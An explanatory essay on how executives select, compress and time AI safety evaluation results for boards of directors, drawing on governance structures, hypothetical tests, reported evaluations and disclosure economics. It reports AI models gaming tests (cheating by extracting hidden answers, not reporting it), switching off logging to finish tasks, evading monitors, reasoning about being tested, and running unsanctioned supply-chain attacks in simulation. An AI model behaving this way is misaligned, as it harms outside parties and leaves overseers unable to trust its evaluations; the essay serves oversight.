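# How management filters the safety evaluation results that reach AI developers' boards

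## Boards, management and safety evaluations

Companies that develop AI models test them for the ability or tendency to cause serious harm. A developer's board of directors can usually delay or stop a model's release, but directors seldom run those tests or read their output. They learn the results mainly from the executives whose work they oversee. Management filtering refers to how executives select, summarise, time and frame that information before directors see it. The term covers honest summarising as well as concealment, because both can leave directors equally uninformed.

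Board papers are the documents that directors receive before or at a meeting, and management usually writes them. These papers and the minutes of meetings rarely become public, so outsiders depend on companies' policies and filings, testimony and journalists' sources. Filings reliably show that a committee exists but reveal little about what its members read.

### What directors do and what executives do

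Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how American corporations are normally governed. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. The directors choose and oversee the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leadership team hires and manages everyone else. Management means the chief executive and the other executives who run the company day to day and report to the board. The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives.

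Decisions about dangerous models follow roughly the same division. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment in a risk report is adequate and what development or release plan follows from it. The board must give explicit approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. Sharma asks who makes sure that the required approvals happen, which is a fair question because executives are presumably the first to characterise the argument that triggers the board's vote.

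Some executives are also directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public, lists its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a director and its president, Daniela Amodei, as chair of the board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also on OpenAI's board. These directors know far more about their companies' models than the other directors do, so the gap in knowledge is mostly between executives and outside directors, who have no job at the company.

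Outside directors typically meet a few times a year and have other work. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, runs the drug company Novartis. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed the heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to OpenAI's boards. They bring experience of running large institutions, but they can't spend their weeks reading test logs, and they usually have no staff of their own inside the developer to do it for them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) argues that many directors need an independent ally within the company because they work part-time and rely on management for information.

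Boards deal with part of the time problem by forming committees, smaller groups of directors that each take on a subject such as accounts, pay or safety. A committee may decide matters itself or only advise the full board. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee as an advisory committee. Its members had 90 days to examine the company's processes and safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors, including Altman, led it at the start, and the other members were five of the company's technical and policy experts, including the heads of preparedness and security. The original membership therefore included managers whose work was under review. Zico Kolter now chairs the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the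 US government.

A board safety committee with members like these can give a test result more time and expertise than a full board can. But the other directors may then hear only the committee's summary of management's summary.

The word "board" can mislead, because several technology companies have had ethics boards or advisory councils that were not boards of directors and had no power over the chief executive. Schuett and colleagues mention Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advised the company's leadership on AI, and Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram.

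### What a test produces

A safety evaluation tests a model for capabilities and tendencies that could cause serious harm, including what it will do when someone pushes it. According to Sharma's account of Anthropic's filing, the company's Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Depending on the findings, the company may delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use.

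Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to test whether a new model could break into a company's computer network without human help. Evaluators build a practice network of thirty machines and put a file on the best-protected one. They give the model a command line, tell it to fetch the file, and allow it twenty attempts of up to 500 commands each. The model gets the file in four of the attempts. In three others, it reaches the machine holding the file but runs out of commands.

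The reported result is "20%". The raw evaluation data are everything used to calculate it: the transcripts and logs of all twenty attempts, the score for each, and the test settings, including the 500-command limit. An engineer who reads the transcripts will notice the three near misses, which the percentage doesn't show, and wonder what the model would do with 1,000 commands.

Developers interpret results using a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for additional safeguards or a decision. If the threshold in the example is "can reliably break into a defended network", an attacker who makes five independent attempts at a 20% success rate has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once, even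 though four successes in twenty may look safely below the threshold. Whether the model has crossed it depends partly on what "reliably" means, and someone has to settle that before the result reaches the directors as a yes or a no.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Directors can read them, but developers usually publish them when they release the model, which is too late for directors to use them in deciding about the release.

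### Who sits above management at six developers

OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Most directors serve on both boards, but Kolter and Christiano are members only of the Foundation's board and attend the Group's as non-voting observers. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety practices across the whole organisation, and the Foundation can halt a model's release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

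At Anthropic, management answers to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority.

Meta and Microsoft are large listed companies that develop models themselves, and management at each reports directly to the company's board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the shareholder votes but owns less than 15% of the shares, according to an article by the reporter Cory Weinberg on founders' share structures. Microsoft also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI Group, but its directors do not oversee OpenAI's management, because the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors.

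Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and its top board is that of Google's parent company, Alphabet. xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so its top board is SpaceX's. Before going public in June 2026, SpaceX adopted a share structure that gives Musk, its chief executive, extra votes, according to Weinberg.

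Test results are probably summarised more heavily for a parent company's board than they would be for a developer's own board, because they pass through more layers of management and compete with more topics for space on the agenda. The leaders of Google DeepMind report to executives at Google and Alphabet before anything reaches Alphabet's directors, who also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. SpaceX's directors also oversee rockets and satellites. This is an inference from how the companies are organised, as neither Alphabet nor SpaceX publishes its board papers.

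The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees elect and remove Anthropic's directors, while the company expects the board to make the consequential decisions about its technology. The trustees' special class of stock entitles them to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the business, and they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter whom Weinberg cites. Still, the Trust's main remedy for a badly informed board is to replace directors. If management keeps an evaluation result from the board, the trustees probably won't hear of it either, unless someone tells them directly.

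Who elects the directors also affects how hard they can press management. At Meta, the executive whom directors oversee has enough votes to decide whether they keep their seats. At Anthropic, the Trust chooses the majority of directors, while a company organised by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes in elections for the remaining seats. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, adds that Daniela Amodei, the president, will sit on the board's nominations committee. The report names only Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee.

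### Three ways to filter, and how they differ from lying

Omission means leaving a result out. Suppose the evaluators in the example above raise the limit to 1,000 commands and start again. The model fetches the file in seven of twelve attempts before the round is cut short because another team needs the machines. Management reports the completed round to the board and leaves out the unfinished one. An interrupted test is weaker evidence than a finished one, which is a respectable reason to leave it out. Every sentence in the board paper is true, but directors cannot ask about the unfinished round because they do not know it took place.

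Compression means reporting a result so briefly that its meaning changes or its weak points disappear. "The model succeeded in 20% of attempts, below our threshold" is a fair summary of the first round, but it leaves out the three near misses, the limit that produced them, and any disagreement among the evaluators about what "reliably" should mean. Compression still leaves directors better off than omission does, because they at least know the test exists and can ask for more.

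Executives can also limit a board's influence through agenda and timing, without changing the content of a report. They usually have a large say in what a board discusses and when its papers go out. They can send directors a complete and accurate report the evening before the meeting, or after the sales team has promised customers a launch date. They can also announce a decision before the overseers have discussed it. Schuett and colleagues describe an example from outside the AI laboratories. In 2022 Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. The ethics board was advisory and had no authority to stop the project. A board of directors could have reversed the announcement, though that would have been harder than stopping the plan beforehand.

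Lying means stating what one believes to be false in order to deceive, as when an executive tells the board that the model never got the file, knowing that it did. Omission, compression and late delivery require no false statement. They can happen when everyone involved acts in good faith, but they can also be deliberate. An executive who leaves out the second round because it would delay the launch deliberately misleads directors without writing anything false. The difference affects both blame and detection. Directors who get hold of the test record can catch a lie by comparing the statement with the record, but to catch an omission they first need to know which tests the company ran.

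Management has a serious argument for filtering results, because no board can read everything. A single test of twenty attempts, each with up to 500 commands, can produce 10,000 commands. A director would need almost 28 hours to read them at ten seconds each, and a developer runs many tests on each model. The three near misses would be harder to find in the full record than in a decent summary. Recognising that they matter also takes expertise, and most of the people who have it work for management. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they come to rely on an ethics board's assessments. Directors who tried to recheck every test could have the same effect.

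Someone has to summarise safety evaluation results for the board, and executives often know the material best, but they also have a launch to deliver. Sharma describes a company that has promised customers a delivery date and reserved computing capacity, while the safety team wants more testing and the finance chief expects a shortfall that quarter. An executive in that position can still write a fair board paper, but directors need to know who decided what to leave out and whether they can see the omitted material without going through that person.

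## How a test result becomes a line in a board paper

A board paper may summarize all of a model's safety tests in a single sentence, such as "The model complied with its instructions in 99.7% of 8,000 test runs". Before anyone writes that sentence, staff choose and configure the tests, run them, score each run, combine the scores and compare the result with a threshold. An internal safety group reviews the outcome, executives get a summary of the review, and someone shortens that summary for directors. An executive then usually presents it aloud. Developers publish little about who does each job, so those details are partly inferred.

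A hypothetical developer has built a model that does office and engineering work without supervision, and its evaluators want to know whether the model will bypass controls that slow it down. They write 40 evaluations, each set in a different kind of work, and run each one 200 times, for a total of 8,000 runs, with a limit of 100 commands per run. In 39 of the evaluations, the model never breaks a rule. In the other one, it has to repair a backup job on a server where a logging program records every command and slows the machine down. In 24 of those 200 runs, the model switches the logging off, finishes the repair and reports success.

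The model failed in 12% of runs in the server evaluation. Across all forty evaluations, it complied in 7,976 of 8,000 runs, or 99.7%. Both figures are correct, but a director who sees only the 99.7% would probably not guess the 12%.

### Which tests happen and which runs count

Evaluators usually propose the tests, but the managers who control computing time and the launch date largely decide how many are run. Suppose the invented team planned forty-three evaluations but dropped three because the simulated company wasn't ready in time. In those three, the model would have worked unattended for several days. Even a director who received all 8,000 transcripts wouldn't know about the dropped tests, because they were never run and so produced no transcripts.

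Evaluators also have to limit how long a model can work and how much computing power it can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising the limits on computing power changes measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks models can solve. A director who sees only a success rate can't tell what those limits were.

The time testers get with a model also affects how much their results show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with the model before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that its low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the testing period was short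 and Astra often reasoned that someone was testing it. A writer short of space could easily keep the excellent-looking percentage and cut the warning.

Once the tests are under way, engineers decide which runs count. Late in 2026 AISI tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model cut the twelfth short. Its record could be reported as either "every completed run" or "11 of 12". Leaving out the interrupted run seems fair here, but readers can judge that only if they know about it.

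A more serious problem was that, in every run, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network also had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI disclosed all of this, but a one-line summary could omit it and still be accurate. A director reading that summary could not tell that the models had started further inside the network than the testers intended.

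### One model, three time horizons

Someone has to decide what counts as a success or a failure. In the invented example, an automated grader flags 31 of the 200 server runs. A researcher reads them and clears seven because the model switched the logging back on at the end. A colleague objects that nobody can tell what the model did while the logging was off. The lead evaluator sides with the researcher, so the official count becomes 24, a failure rate of 12% instead of 15.5%. The count doesn't show that seven of the runs were disputed.

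Scoring rules can make a far bigger difference than that. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently it finishes each one.

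When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what the evaluators did with such runs, according to METR (2026):

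| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR excluded the runs with cheating, which left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

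A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the run as a success probably overstates its ability. But it may have been able to do the work honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions but discards information. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

A board paper that gave only "about 11 hours" would follow METR's standard method but still mislead directors, who would take the figure for an ordinary result when METR itself distrusted it. They also wouldn't see the other two estimates or learn that the model had cheated. A run in which the model cheats is fairly good evidence of how it tends to behave, though weak evidence of what it can do. A capability score that counts the run as a plain failure discards the evidence about behaviour.

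METR's full post reports the cheating alongside the scores. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and notes that models did not reliably report it when asked. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations as 12.6%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* points out that this is a minimum, because the automated monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some cases.

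### Averages, thresholds and approval

A manager or senior evaluator then combines the scores. Whoever averages the forty invented evaluations gives each equal weight, perhaps without noticing, but customers won't divide their work into forty equal parts. If 30% of their tasks resemble the server repair, and the model behaves as it did in the test, it will break a rule in about 3.6% of all tasks, twelve times the average failure rate of 0.3%. A director who reads "99.7% of 8,000 runs" can work out that 24 runs failed, but not whether the failures were spread across the evaluations or all occurred in one.

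For Astra's system card, OpenAI simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and an automated monitor flagged misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, while Sol received 73. In the card's opening summary, OpenAI gives only the overall result, that Astra had roughly half as many serious flags. Much further down, it adds that Astra was flagged more often for one worrying behaviour, searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

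The unit of counting can also mislead. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI says the test involved seven models and 122 runs, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions. One run can contain several actions, so these figures do not show that 16% of runs went wrong. The actions were also spread unevenly across the models. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

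A manager then compares the result with the threshold in the invented developer's safety framework, which requires additional safeguards if a model "repeatedly evades monitoring". The manager will probably conclude that the model is safely below the threshold if they use the 0.3% figure, but may well conclude the opposite if they use the 12% figure for server work. Directors who receive only the conclusion can't tell which figure the manager used.

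Decisions about thresholds often rest on several findings together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how Astra broke out of a browser's protections to run commands on the host computer, and how it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. OpenAI concluded from its whole investigation that Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. This is a sensible way to judge a capability that no single score captures, but directors can't check the decision by comparing a score with a threshold. They need to see the findings and the reasoning that connects them.

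METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, although the main measurement had not produced a usable result. METR explains that it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If a board paper reported only that "an outside evaluator found the model below the Critical threshold", it would suggest that METR had reached this finding by measuring the model, and it would omit that some of the evidence came from OpenAI.

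An internal safety group, typically made up of senior staff from research, security and policy, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. In the invented company, the group reads a ten-page report on the forty evaluations. Two members want to delay the launch, but the group eventually approves it on condition that customers cannot give the model permission to change logging settings. This condition is the most useful thing in the record, because it shows what worried the reviewers. It can easily be lost if "approved on condition that" is shortened to "approved", and then directors can't ask whether anyone has met it.

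### What "29.2%" needs beside it

In September 2026 AISI published a result that would be hard to fit into one line of a board paper. It tested whether OpenAI's models, when stuck on a difficult cybersecurity exercise, would attack people and software outside the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the earlier GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

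The primary report is Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, who describe what happened in a typical severe run. The model received a summary of many failed attempts to solve the exercise. It noticed that part of the target's software matched a real open-source project and proposed attacking that project, although nothing in its instructions suggested this. It then wrote malicious code, created a false identity and asked the project's maintainer to accept the code. A board paper that reported the percentages would need at least these qualifications:

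- Everything took place in a simulation. Other AI models played the tools, websites and people, and no real system was within reach.
- AISI switched off the classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity. They would probably have stopped much of the behaviour.
- A model wrote the 100 scenarios from guidance that included which situations were likely to produce the behaviour. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use.
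- The evaluators ran each scenario five times. Five runs of one scenario resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than five different scenarios would.
- Each run had a limit of 200 turns, and some ended while the model was still trying to create a false identity. The rates are therefore minimums for this test.
- AI judges did the scoring, with instructions that researchers had refined and checked against human review.
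- GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios than the other models.
- Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and sometimes gave their artificiality as a reason to attack. The evaluators could not say how much this contributed to the difference between the models.

The missing classifiers and the choice of scenarios mean that the public faces less danger than 29.2% might suggest, but the limit on turns means that the model would have attacked more often with more time. Someone could write only true sentences and still make the result sound like an artefact of the laboratory by keeping only the reassuring qualifications, or like a forecast by keeping only the alarming ones.

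The largest difference that Souly and colleagues report came from changing the wording of the instructions. The standard instructions listed the parts of the network that the model could attack, which did not include the internet. When the evaluators added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", Astra's complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. These figures come from the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early tests, so they are not comparable with the 29.2%. A board could reasonably conclude that clearer instructions help a great deal but are not enough by themselves.

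People with no stake in a launch also lose such distinctions. Help Net Security's article is accurate, but a reader who combined its headline with its main figure would conclude that Astra attacked in 29.2% of runs after an explicit prohibition. Astra attacked far less often under the explicit version of the instructions.

AISI had also run an earlier version of the test, and OpenAI included those results in the system card it published with the model on 3 September. In that version, Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and published the higher rate, 29.2%, on 28 September. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the test had changed, but a director who had approved the release on the basis of the 12% would need to know that AISI had since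 obtained a higher rate, and why.

### From an executive summary to a spoken answer

Outsiders can't see how OpenAI's executives presented AISI's findings to directors, but they can see how the company summarised its evidence for the public. The Astra system card begins with seven points that OpenAI calls the most important things to know about the launch's safety. The third is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". This fairly describes the results of OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the scope of very difficult hacking tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

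OpenAI does not mention AISI's supply-chain test in the seven points. The test appears in section 8.8 of the card, after many pages of more favourable results. AISI later found Astra more likely than Sol to attack targets outside its scope, the reverse of what OpenAI's test found. Both findings can be right because the situations differed, but the seven points prepare readers for only OpenAI's result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for also leaving out the independent findings. Socket sells protection against attacks of this kind.

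The seven points include some bad news. OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. So whoever wrote the list was willing to include unwelcome results. They may also have regarded 12% in an artificial test as less important than the 54,000 simulated tasks from real work. We can't tell from the list alone whether the omission was a defensible judgement or a convenient one. OpenAI also published a short public version as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026), and people who read only that kind of summary won't know there is a judgement to question.

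The same thing can happen in the invented company. An executive cuts the safety group's report to half a page: "All forty evaluations complete. Overall compliance 99.7%. One low-frequency logging issue, now mitigated." A member of the chief executive's staff then has to fit safety, sales and hiring into one board paper, and shortens the half page to "Safety testing complete: 99.7% compliance, approved for release". The executives have their own reasons to like that sentence, but a neutral writer with a word limit might have written it too.

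Investigators found a similar problem at NASA. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its seven crew members, after foam damaged a wing during launch. While the shuttle was still in orbit, engineers assessed the possible damage and presented their findings to managers on slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) criticises one of the slides in detail. Its title referred to "conservatism" in the test data, which sounds reassuring. In the last line, the engineers noted that the foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the piece used in the tests. The tests therefore provided very little information about the damage to the wing.

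The blog post *PowerPoint* reproduces a passage in which the investigators concluded that "key explanations and supporting information are filtered out" as information moves from analysts to middle managers and then to senior leaders. They could easily see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to life. They were also surprised that NASA officials repeatedly gave them slides instead of technical reports.

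The decisive figures were on the slide. A manager needed to know that the comparison of volumes mattered more than the title, but the format suggested the opposite. Bad slides did not cause the accident by themselves. NASA's managers were also much closer to the engineering than an outside director is to a model evaluation, which if anything makes the NASA example more worrying for directors.

The spoken briefing is the last chance to restore information that the paper left out. A director can ask whether anything in the tests worried the staff, and a good answer may be more useful than the paper. But the briefing also leaves less of a record than any other stage. The invented executive replies, "There was one edge case with logging, and we've fixed it." The minutes probably record that the board discussed safety testing. A year later, nobody could tell from them whether the executive had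 mentioned the 12%, the condition or the two people who wanted to wait.

### What a testable summary contains

Sending directors everything would give them too much to read and could also create security risks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the information a company could show its auditors into four kinds, ranging from policies and organisation charts to evaluations, logs and code. They argue that access to the technical material allows better checks but increases security risks. For example, a transcript of a model breaking into a network could help someone else do the same.

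A short summary can still give directors enough to notice a problem and ask for the right part of the record. It would need at least the following:

- The sample size for each evaluation. This includes the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs, and any runs that the evaluators discarded. In the invented example, all 200 server runs used one scenario, so they reveal little about other servers.
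- The uncertainty. With 24 failures in 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 17%. Even an evaluation with no failures in 200 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. If evaluators don't trust a figure, as METR didn't trust its three, directors need that judgement more than they need the figure.
- The settings that could change the answer. These include limits on time and computing power, the wording of the instructions, the scoring rule and whether the usual safeguards were on. Where evaluators have tried a different setting, both results belong in the summary.
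- The worst results beside the average, with a plain description of what the model did. "It switched off the record of its own actions" tells a director more than "logging issue".
- The tests that staff planned but did not run or finish, with the reasons. A test register, which lists every planned evaluation with its status and result, would let directors check this against something that existed before anyone knew the results.
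- Any dissent, preferably in the dissenters' own words. An executive who summarises an objection that he or she has already overruled may not do it justice.
- The changes since the last draft. OpenAI keeps a public change log for the Astra system card. On 9 September it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had affected. A similar log for a board paper would show directors if "12% in server work" had become "99.7% overall" between Monday and Thursday.

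For the invented model, all of this fits in one paragraph:

> We ran 40 evaluations of 200 runs each, and the model broke no rules in 39 of them. In the other evaluation, a server repair, it switched off the logging in 24 of 200 runs (12%, plausible range 8% to 17%). One evaluator would count 31 runs. Every run stopped at 100 commands and lacked the monitoring that customers will have. We did not run three planned tests of work lasting several days. The safety group approved release on the condition that customers cannot let the model change logging settings. Two members preferred to delay. Monday's draft included the 12% figure but did not mention the disputed runs.

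A director who wanted to check that paragraph could ask for the transcripts of the seven disputed runs. Reading them at ten seconds a command would take at most about two hours.

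## Why selective reporting works and when directors can see through it

An executive who sends directors the longer paragraph takes a risk, because directors will ask questions about "12%" that they would not ask about "99.7%". Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what informed people reveal when they can leave things out but cannot lie, and what a careful listener should infer from what is left out. Most of this work concerns sellers and buyers, or companies and investors. Here, executives are in the seller's position and directors are in the buyer's. Economists assume that the informed side wants a particular answer, so their results are less useful when nobody had a motive for leaving out the detail.

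### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted them, and he may be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". For the same reason, "at least six" must mean exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this might as well state the number.

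The argument also applies to failure rates. Suppose directors know that an executive has measured how often a model breaks rules in server work, and that the rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 20%. If every executive stayed silent, directors would assume the average, 10%, so executives with lower rates would do better to report them. Only those with rates between 10% and 20% would then stay silent, and directors would assume that a silent executive's rate was 15%. Executives with rates below 15% would now report too, and so on until directors assume that any silent executive has a rate of 20%. Economists call this unravelling.

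Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them. Write θ for the product's quality, x for everything the salesman knows and r(x) for what he reports. E[θ | x] is the buyer's best estimate of quality after seeing all of x, and E[θ | r(x)] is the estimate after seeing only the report. The salesman can always show everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate:

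E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x

A buyer who understands how the salesman selects what to report will be right on average. Over all possible values of x, both sides of the inequality therefore average to E[θ], the estimate before anyone reports. Since one side is never smaller than the other and their averages are the same, the two sides must be equal. So the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

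Suspicion alone would protect directors in that position. But the argument requires that they can check what executives tell them, that reporting costs nothing, and that they know executives have the information. Milgrom admits that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests an alternative in which the number of data items is random and the buyer can't verify it, which is much closer to what directors face.

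The cost of reporting can by itself stop the unravelling partway. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the standard treatment. Suppose a safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Let c be the cost of reporting it, measured in the same points, and T the lowest score that an executive will report. An executive with a score of exactly T gets T − c by reporting and T/2, the average of all scores below T, by staying silent. These are equal when T = 2c, so executives conceal scores below 10 if reporting costs the equivalent of 5 points, and scores below 40 if it costs 20.

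Reporting a bad result to a board takes staff time, creates a written record that a court might later see, and exposes dangerous technical detail to more people. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) analyses senders who know how burdensome disclosure is for them, while the audience can only guess. Senders disclose more when the burden is smaller, and full disclosure is sometimes possible despite it. But the audience's uncertainty about the burden makes silence harder to interpret. A director who hears that a transcript was left out of the board paper "for security reasons" can't easily tell whether that was the real reason.

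### When directors don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One reason is that investors may not know whether a manager has any news. A manager with no news can't prove it, so one with bad news can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that in several later studies, too, unravelling fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence exists and the sender can't prove there is no more.

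Suppose that before any test, directors think a model has a 0.4 probability of being unsafe. Call this u. A test gives a conclusive answer with probability q = 0.8, whether the model is safe or not, and conclusive answers are always right. Executives report good results and nothing else. Out of 100 such models:

| | Test conclusive | Test inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (40 models) | 32: executives stay silent | 8: executives have nothing to report |
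| Safe (60 models) | 48: executives report the result | 12: executives have nothing to report |

Directors hear nothing about 52 models, of which 40 are unsafe. After silence, then, the probability that a model is unsafe is 0.40/0.52, or about 77%. In symbols:

P(unsafe | silence) = u / [u + (1 − u)(1 − q)]

An executive with a bad result still gains by saying nothing, because disclosing it would raise directors' estimate of the probability that the model is unsafe from 77% to 100%. When the executive is silent, directors can't tell whether the test was one of the 32 with bad results or one of the 20 that were inconclusive. Silence is stronger evidence of a bad result when fewer tests are inconclusive. If 95% of tests are conclusive, silence means a 93% probability that the model is unsafe, but if only half are, it means 57%. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows more generally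 that silence points more strongly to concealment when the sender is more likely to have information.

A board that does not know about the test cannot infer anything from management's silence, so its estimate of the probability that a model is unsafe stays at 40%. Whether this affects its decision depends on how much confidence directors require before release. If they approve any model that is more likely safe than not, a board that knows about the test will refuse all 52 models whose results it hasn't seen, while an unaware board will approve them, including the 40 unsafe ones. If directors require 90% confidence that a model is safe, both boards will refuse all 52. A high standard of proof therefore gives some protection when management withholds results from tests that directors have never heard of, although it does nothing about misleading evidence that they have seen.

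Directors could easily be unaware in this way. In the invented company, nobody outside the evaluation team may know about the three tests of multi-day work. Former OpenAI directors have complained of learning important things late or not at all. Executives may also have good reason not to raise the subject. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) describes a contract negotiation in which one side knows of a possibility that the other has not thought of. In some cases, the informed side's only rational choice is not to mention it.

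Honest executives also lose from selective reporting. In the example, 12 of the models that the informed board refuses are safe, and their executives concealed nothing. The tests were inconclusive, but the executives could not prove this.

All these percentages depend on invented inputs. Nobody outside a developer knows how often its tests are conclusive, and the developer may not know either. The theory also predicts less candour than researchers observe in at least one setting. Smith notes that managers of public companies often disclose bad news, and more of it than these models can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or may fear lawsuits over silence. Both reasons could apply to executives who meet the same directors every few months, so a missing result isn't proof that anyone hid it.

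### What a test register changes

In the example above, a test register would have a large effect even if it showed only whether each test was conclusive. Directors could then separate the 52 unreported models into 32 with conclusive tests and 20 with inconclusive ones. All 32 in the first group must be unsafe, because executives would have reported any good result. In the second group, 8 of the 20 are unsafe, so directors would return to their original estimate of a 40% chance that a model is unsafe.

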